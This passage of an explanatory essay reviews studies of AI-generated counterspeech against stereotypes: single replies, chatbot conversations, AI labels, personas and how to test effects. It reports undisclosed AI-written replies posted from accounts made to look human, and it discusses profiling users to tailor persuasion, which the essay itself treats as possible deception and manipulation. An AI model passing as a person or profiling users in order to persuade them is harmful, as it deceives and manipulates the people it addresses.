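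The design can't show why the generated replies did worse, because they differed from the preset ones in being both tailored and machine-written. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the text as AI-written and felt deceived, but they didn't ask them. A different model might also do better, though the researchers tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality. More recently, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about tailoring, using a method that adapts replies to a Reddit user's earlier comments.

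The experiment provides only limited evidence about stereotypes. Many of the posts were hateful in ways that didn't involve a generalisation, and an author may delete a post because of the warning about their career without changing their beliefs.

### Longer conversations

Unlike a single reply, a conversation lets readers object and lets a model respond to their reasons for holding a belief. Models are generally persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they are now more persuasive than human experts. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, three rounds of conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 19%, and the effect showed no sign of fading two months later.

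Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, ran a similar study of attitudes to Latin American immigrants. They analysed 658 white, non-Latine US adults, who each gave an opinion on immigration and then had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, knowing it was an AI. Its replies supported one of three views: that immigrants and other Americans share one identity, that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, or that the groups are separate and hard to reconcile. In a control condition, its replies changed the subject to technology.

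The conversations about a shared or dual identity made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group (d = −0.32 and −0.29) but did not significantly increase their belief in the value of diversity. People who had discussed a shared identity said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing a petition (d = 0.24, p = 0.032), although the overall test across the four conditions was not significant. Participants could also leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants. They signed up for an average of 0.30 in the shared condition, 0.31 in the dual condition and 0.27 in the control group, differences that could easily be due to chance.

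The arguments for separateness had no measurable effect compared with the control. This is mildly reassuring about misuse, but one experiment with an older model isn't conclusive.

Even the change in how people saw immigrants is less certain than it looks. After the conversation, participants were asked what the chatbot had mainly talked about, and Jeboda and colleagues excluded those who answered wrongly. They relaxed this rule for the shared-identity condition because 65% had failed, but still excluded about 35% of people there, compared with 25% in the dual-identity condition and 2% in the control. People who resisted the argument may have been more likely to misremember it, and if so, excluding them would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. Analysing everyone assigned to a condition would have avoided this problem.

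Other trials use a chatbot in place of a member of the other group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans talked with an AI that played someone from the opposing party. This reduced their hostility, and the chatbot's friendliness alone can't explain the reduction, because the control group had an equally polite conversation about something apolitical. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) tests a chatbot that speaks for another group, and cites an experiment in Afghanistan in which an AI that facilitated discussions between ethnic groups reduced prejudice and anxiety. Participants in that experiment were also talking to each other, so the reduction can't be attributed to the AI alone.

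Conversations thus look more promising than single replies, but they were tested in a different setting. Participants in the immigration trial were paid to write at least ten words in every round. Someone who has just written that women are bad at science hasn't agreed to a five-round discussion, and most bystanders will read a reply for only a few seconds. The conspiracy result may also not apply well to stereotypes. A model can refute a conspiracy theory's factual claims one by one, but someone can accept every fact about women scientists and still believe that women are bad at science.

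### Telling readers that a machine wrote the reply

Bär and colleagues posted from accounts with unisex English names, which they made look natural by also posting remarks about sunsets and sharing posts from NASA. They did not disclose in the replies that a model had written some of them, but they debriefed the recipients after the experiment. The results therefore apply to AI-written replies that are not labelled as such, whether or not readers detect them.

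Labeling a reply as AI-generated might not make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages changed people's views by about the same amount whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody. Jeboda and colleagues cite evidence that people see chatbots as relatively objective and feel less judged by them, which could even make a counter-fact more persuasive.

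Empathy may be different, because Bär and colleagues cite work suggesting that people react badly when they learn that a sympathetic message came from a machine. "I can see why it looks that way" also sounds odd from a system with no experience of a science class. If a forum labels its replies as machine-generated, it should probably have the model stick to facts and arguments and leave sympathy to people. None of these studies tested a label on a reply to a stereotype, so this recommendation is a guess from related evidence.

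There is a good case for disclosing that a reply was generated, even if disclosure reduces its effect. A public reply implies that someone in the community cared enough to object. If nobody did, the reply misleads both the person who made the remark and the people it was about, and they may trust real objections less once they find out.

### Who should post, and for whom

Who objects can matter more than the wording of the objection. In a Twitter experiment published in 2017, Kevin Munger used accounts he controlled to rebuke people who had used a racist slur. The rebukes reduced their use of the slur mainly when the account seemed to belong to a white man with many followers. A forum could copy this method by giving its model a persuasive persona, but that would repeat the deception on a larger scale. An honest alternative is for a respected member to post the reply under their own name,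 with a model's help if they want it.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because the replies didn't sound like them and felt inauthentic. A model could instead supply a checked statistic and a rough draft, and the person posting could add what only a person can honestly say, such as that their own physics teacher was a woman.

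Since the evidence that replies persuade people is weak, the best reason to reply may be to help the people the remark insults. According to *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, some studies find that counterspeech makes targets and bystanders feel more empowered, although others find that it provokes more hate. A reply meant to help targets must be true and avoid the condescending compliments that raters disliked, but it can be short and doesn't have to persuade the person who made the remark.

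Human review is necessary but won't make a reply persuasive. Bär and colleagues checked that each reply was appropriate, unbiased and culturally sensitive, but the generated ones still didn't help. A reviewer can catch an invented statistic, notice that the poster was quoting someone else's sexism, or decide not to reply. The last option matters because a reply can draw attention to a post that almost nobody has seen. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) lists amplification and backlash among the risks of automated replies.

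Tailoring replies to individuals needs additional limits. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* acknowledges that a system reading someone's old comments to work out how to persuade them could just as easily manipulate them. It recommends limiting profiling and letting users and communities contest automated replies or opt out of them. For a remark like "women are bad at science", the remark and the thread around it should be enough context for a reply.

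A platform can test whether its replies work by randomly withholding them from some qualifying posts and comparing what happens next. Detecting a rise in deletions from 7% to 10% with 80% power would take about 1,350 post authors in each group. Few forums get that many stereotyping remarks in a year, so smaller ones would have to pool their data. A survey of bystanders could use fewer people if it measured the belief that the reply disputed. It should measure that belief again a week later, because the effects in Lai's experiments had disappeared by then.
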